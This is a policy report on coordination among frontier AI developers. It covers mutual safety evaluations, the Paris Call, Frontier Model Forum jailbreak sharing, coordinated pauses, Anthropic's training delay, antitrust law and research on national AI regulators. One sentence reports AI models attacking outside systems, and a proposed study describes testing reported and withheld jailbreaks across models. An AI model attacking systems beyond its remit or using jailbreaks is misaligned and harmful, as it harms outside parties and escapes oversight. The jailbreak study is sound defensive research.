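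Still, the public learned from the exercise which models were tested, how they were tested and how they failed, which the Forum's updates do not disclose. OpenAI also learned from Anthropic's unusual scenarios. A company that designs both a model and its tests may overlook the same problem in both, and a rival has a good reason to look harder. The rival also has a reason to make the other company look bad, so publishing both sets of results is a useful check.

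The exercise depended on goodwill, which was already limited. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that August over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reported that Anthropic expected closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of its safety work.

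### Shared alerts under the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories want faster warnings among companies, among governments, and between the two. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) covers serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI, and early signs of serious harm. It also calls for a common way to classify incidents, because companies might otherwise rate the severity of the same incident differently. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, who could report problems that their employers had chosen not to share.

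There is no new alert system yet. The signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked enforcement power.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contained the first list of signatories, with six governments and ten companies. A Dutch list published the next day had nine governments and nine companies, and its additions included Britain and Japan. Of the Forum's six members, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, while Google, Meta and Amazon were on neither list. Neither the United States nor China signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

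### Developers outside the Forum

xAI, France's Mistral AI and all Chinese developers are outside the Forum. If a jailbreak also works on their models, attackers can switch to those models after Forum members repair their own safeguards. In February the Forum planned a trial of voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to build more channels to governments and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

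The Forum argues that starting with a small group and a narrow purpose lets members build trust and exchange useful information. This is a reasonable way to begin, and a much larger group would find it harder to keep a jailbreak secret. But the large companies already in the Forum are the developers least likely to need its help. A smaller developer with a capable model and a handful of safety staff would gain more from each warning.

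Chinese developers would be the hardest to include, because the Forum's members also use it to stop some Chinese developers from copying American models. A company is unlikely to share details of its weaknesses with competitors who are working together against it. A separate channel, limited to jailbreaks and urgent warnings, might be easier for both sides to accept.

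## Agreements to slow development and the limits set by antitrust law

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn each other about a dangerous model and still keep building their own. It is much harder for competitors to agree to delay or stop their work. Each loses money by keeping the agreement and can gain by breaking it, as in the two-developer game. In the United States, the agreement may also be illegal, because a court could see competitors who agree to hold back a product as a cartel.

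### A coordinated pause, step by step

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps. For the imaginary model that can find and exploit software flaws, they would work like this:

1. Testers evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities.
2. It fails. The developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
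3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. That includes the rival a few weeks behind.
4. During the pause, researchers study the hacking ability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Without the third step, the rival could use the pause to overtake. But that step could also reward a developer that has fallen behind for reporting a failure, since the leader would then have to stop too. The leader, meanwhile, would have a reason to run easy tests. How well the agreement works therefore depends heavily on who runs the tests and who decides which models are "similar".

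Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | Why developers would pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure only | Little, if each decides alone |
| Contract | They promise each other to use outside testers, report failures and pause | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with one auditor, who tells all of them when any model fails | Uncertain |
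| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders it | None for obeying the law |

A voluntary slowdown is legally safe but unreliable, because any developer can keep developing. A contract is more reliable but carries the greatest legal risk. A shared auditor is meant to avoid this trade-off, but Felstead thinks it may still amount to a joint restriction, since one company's failed test would stop another company's product.

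### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

A coordinated pause would slow every developer but leave them all in business. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it would instead remove OpenAI as a competitor and could speed up the rival. Felstead points out that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but helping a rival would presumably need the rival's consent, and that could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output. The charter does not define a safety-conscious project or say how close to building AGI the project must be. OpenAI would decide both, so a rival couldn't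 count on its help.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it did

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

Dario Amodei took up the idea in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's models had attacked outside systems. He asked for three things:

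- Every frontier developer should give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.
- Democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

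*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

On 30 November Anthropic, acting on its own, delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and it moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on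 improving future ones.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Anthropic wants other companies to delay too. OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Developers agreed in September that everyone should slow down, but by early December no other developer appears to have announced a delay to match Anthropic's.

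### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Both assessments may be right, since a delay can cost a company a lot of money and still hardly change when a dangerous model arrives.

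Delaying a training run by six weeks sets a developer back by less than six weeks, mainly because research continues. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every six months, the developer needs about 15% less after six weeks. A training run of 100 days then takes about 85, so it finishes 27 days late instead of 42. During the delay, the company's researchers can also use its previous model to help them and test new ideas on smaller ones.

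Rivals further reduce the effect of a delay. If a competitor is three weeks behind and doesn't stop, a six-week delay by the leader postpones the first model of that kind by three weeks at most, and the competitor then takes the lead.

Waiting periods affect research more directly because they keep the newest model out of it:

| Wait before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
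|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are also medians from the AI Futures Project, and they assume that developers keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence, with a 14-day wait delaying it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They used the same group's model, so this is not an independent check. They say the effect is modest because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day offer nearly left him speechless.

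The six-week delay could still matter if it changes what other companies do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that good practices spread because companies compete for staff who care about them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company leading the race also encourages others to race. But rivals can respond only to restraint they can see, and outsiders can't easily tell when a company starts pretraining. Anthropic's evaluators may therefore be more useful for coordination than the delay itself.

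### What American antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that slows down on its own has not made an agreement, so Anthropic would face little risk under Section 1 if it alone delayed development until January. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to wait until then, a court would have to decide whether to treat the agreement as automatically illegal (the per se rule) or to weigh its effects on competition (the rule of reason).

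Under the *per se* rule, agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are automatically illegal, whatever the motive. Courts judge all other agreements under the "rule of reason", by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Most antitrust cases fall under this second test.

An agreement to pause looks like a restriction of output, and Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn it automatically. Judges sometimes make exceptions when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when a product can't exist without some cooperation, as with sports leagues, which need common rules. AI developers could try both arguments, though rival chatbots can exist without a joint pause.

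Even the more flexible test might not save an agreement to pause development. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price before a client chose one of them, arguing that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Developers that want to pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a stronger case if they showed that the pause improves their products, for instance because hospitals will buy only models they can trust.

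Sharing information carries a separate risk. Developers could usually exchange a test for hacking ability with little risk, but if they also shared launch dates or planned prices, they could compete less without signing an agreement. Launch dates are difficult to keep private when planning a pause, because a developer can hardly promise to delay a model without revealing when it had meant to launch it.

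The Justice Department, the FTC, states and private plaintiffs can all enforce these rules, and a private plaintiff who wins can usually collect three times the damage suffered. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) described one such case nine days after Amodei's September essay came out. The plaintiffs accuse the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers. They will need facts that point to an actual agreement, since the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour alone is not enough. Public support for the same essay seems weak evidence of an agreement, but even a weak case costs money to defend and may discourage the companies from meeting.

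### Four ways to give developers more legal certainty

Felstead thinks much safety cooperation is probably already lawful, but that uncertainty about the law discourages it. Felstead considers two kinds of legislation and two steps agencies could take without Congress.

Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees a case-by-case test for joint research. Partners who notify the authorities also face ordinary rather than triple damages. The law probably covers joint safety testing already, but it excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products, so a pause might get no protection. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review. The precedent about engineers would still be a problem unless Congress also told courts to count safety as a benefit.

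Congress could model an antitrust exemption for AI developers on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a similar exemption for sharing information or assistance about the risks of frontier models. It would suit the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks very well, but probably would not cover an agreement to stop training. Such protection can also expire, as the 2015 law did for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress extended it for a limited time.

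The two federal antitrust agencies could issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Their earlier guidelines, in force from 2000 until the agencies withdrew them in December 2024, had "safety zones" for arrangements they would normally leave alone. A joint research project qualified if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. A pause involving every frontier developer would leave no such rivals, so it would need a separate safety zone.

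A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a review letter on whether the department would challenge it. This can be quick. During the pandemic in 2020, the agencies promised answers within a week, and the department soon cleared a plan by medical suppliers to cooperate on protective equipment. But neither a letter nor guidelines would stop a private lawsuit.

Legislation has come closest to success. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but it does not appear to have become law. The companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a request the administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption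 Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The agencies do not seem to have published new guidelines or a review letter on an AI pause.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers need less help than this debate suggests, because several existing routes leave room for collective safety work. That seems right for testing and warnings, but an agreement to stop development is much harder to fit into existing law.

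### The European exemption

EU law also bans agreements that limit production or technical development, but the treaty contains an exemption. Competitors may cooperate if doing so improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

A 2023 regulation applies this exemption automatically to many joint research projects, but partners that compete with each other qualify only if they together hold no more than 25% of the market. Felstead quotes the regulation's reasoning that pooling complementary skills is likely to promote progress. The automatic exemption generally excludes agreements to limit output, so developers planning a pause would have to meet the treaty's four conditions.

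Two decisions by the European Commission show how antitrust law might treat agreements among AI developers. In 1999 it allowed nearly all of Europe's washing machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because lower pollution would benefit society. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to withhold dangerous AI models resembles the washing machine agreement, while an agreement not to exceed a minimum safety standard resembles the carmakers' agreement.

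European law therefore gives developers a clearer way to argue that a pause benefits the public. But they have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and they may be wrong. An American developer that sells in Europe must comply with both American and European law.

### Safety as cover for a cartel

A slowdown could be very profitable for developers. Suppose five developers each spend $3 billion on a new flagship model every six months. If they agree to wait nine months between models instead, each saves $2 billion a year without raising prices. Customers get improvements later, and the leaders are less likely to be overtaken.

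Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible reason for competitors to take part, but cartels also offer this to their members. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

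Companies have misused safety standards before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to vote at a fire-safety association's meeting and narrowly kept plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court upheld their liability in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). One antitrust expert in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an antitrust exemption with this kind of history in mind. Most of the other experts the Chamber consulted also rejected an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many there were, so their answers are informed opinion but may not represent the field.

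None of this shows that the developers are insincere, and Anthropic has accepted a delay that its rivals have not matched. But regulators can't judge motives reliably, so they would do better to look at the terms of an agreement. A pause is easier to defend if it starts when a model fails an independent test, ends when published conditions are met, and leaves newcomers able to pass the same tests. An open-ended promise to release models less often would deserve much more suspicion.

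If a government orders a pause, most of the antitrust problem disappears. Developers don't violate antitrust law by obeying the order, and an authority can punish those who cheat. Amodei now wants legislation that would block models whose capabilities advance faster than their safeguards, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Officials would then decide when a pause starts and ends, though companies could still lobby for terms that suit them.

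Informal government approval would not exempt an agreement to slow development from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The regular meetings promised in the White House accord therefore offer companies little protection if they use them to agree on a slowdown.

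The Defense Production Act offers a middle course by giving companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and the antitrust authorities monitor. Officials used it for medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress wrote the Act mainly to help companies produce more in an emergency, so using it to slow AI development would stretch its purpose.

An American mandate would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. The AI Futures Project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right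 about the time needed, an antitrust exemption would remove one obstacle to a slowdown, but probably not the largest.

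## What research has tested and what it has not

The estimate that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days comes from a forecasting model, because nobody has yet observed all the frontier developers slowing down. Evidence on AI authorities is also limited. Many are new and some have never decided a case, so researchers have mostly studied laws, bills and government announcements, which describe an authority's powers but not how well it uses them.

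### Sorting Europe's national authorities

Parisini and Dervishaj (2025), in *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act*, compared the early plans of eight member states, working mainly from bills, government resolutions and official websites. They classified each country by how many bodies shared the work, whether those bodies were new, and whether each covered all of AI or only its own sector. Finland, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Malta had split the work among several bodies, and only Hungary and Poland planned to create new ones.

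Some of these plans later changed. When Parisini and Dervishaj classed Poland's authority as government-controlled, a draft law would have let the prime minister appoint its chair. The final law gave that power to parliament.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) examined 14 national designs as they stood in July 2025 and also found that most countries relied on existing regulators. The sample was uneven, since it included a proposal from a minor Bulgarian party and a German draft that the government had not endorsed. The source with the widest coverage is a database of 72 authorities in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) uses it to classify oversight as distributed in 20 of the 30 countries, centralised in eight and undecided in two.

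The studies disagree about some of the same countries:

| Country | Parisini and Dervishaj | Cabas Arráiz |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Centralised | Distributed |
| Luxembourg | Fragmented | Centralised |
| Malta | Fragmented | Centralised |
| Poland | Centralised | Not among the eight centralised countries |

Changed plans may explain part of this, but the definitions also differ. Parisini and Dervishaj count Italy as centralised because both of its agencies answer to the government. Cabas Arráiz looks for one primary authority and counts Spain as centralised, although interface, a think tank, found seven market surveillance authorities there. A researcher who asked whether centralised countries enforce the AI Act better could get a different answer from each list. Counting the bodies that can investigate and fine a company would be a safer measure.

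### A scoring system without a ranking

In August 2026, researchers proposed a way to score the AI policies of China, the EU, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, divide 25 criteria into five categories of equal weight:

| Category | Criteria | Weight of each criterion in the total |
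|---|---|---|
| Risk governance and safety | 5 | 4% |
| Effectiveness and feasibility | 6 | 3.3% |
| Comprehensiveness and scope | 5 | 4% |
| User rights, protection and agency | 4 | 5% |
| Socioeconomic impact and innovation | 5 | 4% |

Each criterion has several parts. Evaluators score each part from 1 (no provision) to 5 (fully specified) and cite the text that supports the score. If they can't tell whether a provision exists, they leave that part unscored instead of giving it a 1. They should also score separately before discussing their differences, so readers can see how often the scores agreed.

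These rules are sensible, but Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet fully scored any of the eight. Their only worked example concerns legal force, where the EU and South Korea score 5 and Singapore scores 2. South Korea scores 5 even though its fines are small and currently suspended. The framework measures what a policy provides on paper, and its designers say it does not measure enforcement or results.

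The weights also produce odd effects. Enforceability counts for 3.3% of the total score, less than economic growth at 4%. Legal force is one of at least four parts of enforceability, so it counts for at most 0.8%. If Singapore replaced its voluntary guidance with a binding law, its score for legal force could rise by three points, but its total score would rise by no more than 0.025. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category results, and the total is probably not useful to readers interested in regulators.

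*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates more loosely, calling the EU system's resilience "adequate" partly because if one of the 27 or more national authorities fails, others may compensate. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has yet seen an authority fail under the AI Act, and an Irish medicines regulator could hardly take over the Central Bank's cases.

### Twenty places without a frontier developer

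*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is the largest recent study of legal texts. It covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to the end of July 2026 and found 101 relevant documents. They recorded each provision on assessing risks, testing AI, banning dangerous uses or reporting incidents. They also recorded where a full search found nothing, which many surveys of AI law do not do.

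Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on testing or checking AI, 90 mentioned self-assessment and six were binding. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on what it found. Britain's institute, which has no power over the companies it tests, is therefore typical.

Schwab and colleagues took many of their categories from the AI Act, which they acknowledge made the EU likely to look the most complete. They write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, but their detailed results include such a requirement in South Korea. This inconsistency suggests that even careful readers can struggle to classify a short legal text.

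In an interview, a Japanese expert told the research team something the texts could not show, that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, Japan's AI Promotion Act may have more force than its lack of penalties suggests. But this claim comes from one anonymous expert, whose main example was the screening of telecoms suppliers. The team interviewed experts on only three countries and checked the other 17 jurisdictions by correspondence.

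### Interviews and enforcement records

A few other studies go beyond legal texts. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, start-ups, associations and civil society groups. It examined how the EU could make the AI Act simpler to apply, but did not show whether one authority works better than several.

Enforcement records bear more directly on that question. In *What should be the role of DPAs*, Mazur examined how active European data protection authorities have been on AI. Most had already enforced privacy law in cases about automated decisions, and Mazur considers them well suited to overseeing high-risk AI. This supports using experienced regulators, but it does not show that they would decide AI cases faster or better than a new body.

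More research could follow the example of the study that scored 16 companies on their 2023 promises to the White House, based on what the companies had publicly done.

### What specialists call open questions

In February 2026, many of the people who had proposed a new technology regulator for the United States met at the New Digital Regulator Summit. Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026), in *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, listed the questions that they thought still needed research. They had already collected more than 20 papers, books, bills and other works on the idea. Their open questions include:

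- Should a commission or a single director run the agency?
- What would protect its work when a new president takes office?
- How can its design help to prevent regulatory capture?
- Should its money come from Congress each year, or from a fee or tax on the industry?
- How do enforcement tools compare in speed, cost and effectiveness?
- Should it license companies, and would licences, trials or sandboxes be the best way to test products before release?

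The choice between a commission and a director depends partly on the courts. Commissioners usually serve overlapping terms, so a new president inherits some of them, while a director can decide faster and is easier to blame. If a president can dismiss commissioners at will, a commission loses much of its stability but may still be slow. Lenhart and Ramzanali therefore link the choice to legal challenges to *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 Supreme Court decision that protected commissioners from dismissal over policy disagreements.

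People who favour a new agency consider these basic matters unsettled, even though they would gain from presenting the answers as known. Their agenda covers how to handle overlaps with existing agencies, but not whether a new agency would get better results than those agencies would with more money and staff. The proposed regulator would also deal with competition, privacy and media, so some of the answers may not apply to frontier AI.

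### Testing central against distributed oversight

None of the comparisons above measures the results of central and distributed oversight, and Parisini and Dervishaj leave that to future research. The nearest evidence comes from privacy law. Zhou (2025) attributes inconsistent decisions, inefficient enforcement and weak deterrence under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to its reliance on national authorities, and expects similar problems under the AI Act. This evidence concerns how work is divided between countries, so it supports having the AI Office in Brussels oversee general-purpose models but gives little indication of whether Poland's single authority will do better than Ireland's 13.

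Researchers could test that by arranging for the same complaint to be filed in every member state. Suppose companies in many countries use software that claims to read workers' emotions, which the AI Act bans in most cases. Workers or a campaign group in each country would complain on the same day. The researchers would record how long each authority took to reply and decide, what it ordered, and whether a court overturned the decision. They would then compare the results between countries with more and fewer authorities responsible for such cases. Cabas Arráiz's database could be a starting point for counting those authorities, once the researchers had checked its categories.

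One precedent is the set of 101 complaints about data transfers to the United States that the privacy group noyb filed with authorities across Europe in August 2020. Austria's authority was the first to decide one, about 16 months later.

The main confounder would be resources, because a well-funded, well-staffed authority may be fast under any design. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights points to differences in staff, technology and money among data protection authorities. Procedures also vary. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation, found that countries differ in how they divide enforcement between authorities and courts in workplace privacy cases.

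Comparing each country with its own past would remove some of this problem. Suppose AI cases take nine months in centralised countries and 12 in distributed ones, so centralisation appears to save three months. If similar privacy cases had earlier taken six months in the centralised countries and 11 in the distributed ones, the centralised group was already five months faster. Its lead has shrunk to three months, so centralisation may have lengthened cases by two months.

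The privacy figures would need cleaning first, since the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung describes enforcement data as limited and inconsistent. With only 27 countries, the result would be rough, but still better than anything available now.

### Testing whether confidential warnings work

The Frontier Model Forum publishes no figures on its members' warnings, but outsiders with access to a model could learn a good deal by checking whether a jailbreak still works on it.

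Researchers would collect about 80 new jailbreaks that work on models from several companies. They would report a random half, each to a single Forum member, and withhold the rest. For 30 days they would test all of them on the other members' models. If the reported jailbreaks stopped working on those models sooner than the withheld ones, members were probably sharing the warnings.

The main confounder is that developers constantly update their models and may fix a flaw without having received a report of it. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by tracking the jailbreaks they did not report. If 30% of the unreported jailbreaks and 60% of the reported ones stopped working within the month, a study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing models from xAI and Mistral, which are not Forum members, would help show whether developers had learned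 of the jailbreaks outside the Forum.

The researchers should use jailbreaks that produce forbidden but fairly harmless answers, and report every jailbreak at the end. Companies that knew about the experiment might share more than usual, so the Forum could agree to it without telling members when it would start. The study would measure how fast members fix problems but not how many attacks they prevent.

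### Do release reviews make models safer?

Proposals for reviewing models before release rest largely on comparisons with other industries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that regulators could eventually approve both training runs and releases, as they approve rocket launches and some biological experiments. Belfield gives no data on how such approvals would affect AI.

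Delay should be easy to measure if governments publish how long their reviews take, but neither the United States nor China does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that public reporting on governments' assessments of models was "uncommon and limited". The US government's request probably delayed OpenAI's open launch of GPT-5.6 by about 12 days, but one case isn't enough to calculate an average.

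Safety is harder to measure because the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose reviews cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without one would rise only from about 82% to 90%, so a decade without a disaster would be weak evidence that the reviews worked. Researchers could instead count the serious flaws that reviewers find and developers fix before launch. Britain's institute has found such flaws in OpenAI's safeguards, but a fair count would need every result, including those that embarrass a developer.

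According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), private evaluators depend on the goodwill of a few companies, work to very short deadlines and may face limits on what they can report.

### Countries outside the richest

Two studies from 2026 partly fill the gap on poorer countries. One, by Schwab and colleagues, includes Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. They found that bills in Kenya and Nigeria would place demanding duties on developers, but neither had passed by the end of July. South Africa had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April. The study can't show whether regulators in these countries have the staff to carry out such laws.

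In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues studied documents from 12 African AI evaluation projects and from three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. They asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, money and access to models. African teams often supplied languages, data and test questions while foreign institutions controlled the rest. Teams that designed a test without controlling these resources never achieved more than partial independence.

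A country could join the network, and even set up an institute, without being able to check a developer's claims for itself. In a 2025 test of AI agents, for example, Kenya's researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Britain and Singapore led the exercise and its main tests. The documents do not show Kenya running any model, though it may have done more than they record.

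### Keeping expert staff

Almost every design in this field depends on a few skilled people, but no study seems to have measured how long they stay in their jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier models. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known non-profits, have roughly 21–50 and 15–20 staff respectively. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), a study of AI sandboxes, describes national regulators' technical expertise in assessing AI as limited or absent, depending on the country.

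Pay may help explain why public authorities lack AI experts. Parisini and Dervishaj point out that private employers can often pay specialists in AI and cybersecurity more than a public authority can, but they do not compare salaries. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Office and national authorities are short of staff, especially people with expertise in AI agents. A shortage alone doesn't show whether experts left or never applied.

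There is even less evidence on departures. CyberScoop reported that a director of CAISI, the US testing centre, was out after three months, but that is one political appointment. Staff totals reveal little about turnover, because an institute with 100 experts might have kept them all for years or recently replaced half. If these bodies published how many experts joined and left each year, and how many went to work for the developers they had tested, researchers could begin to compare them.
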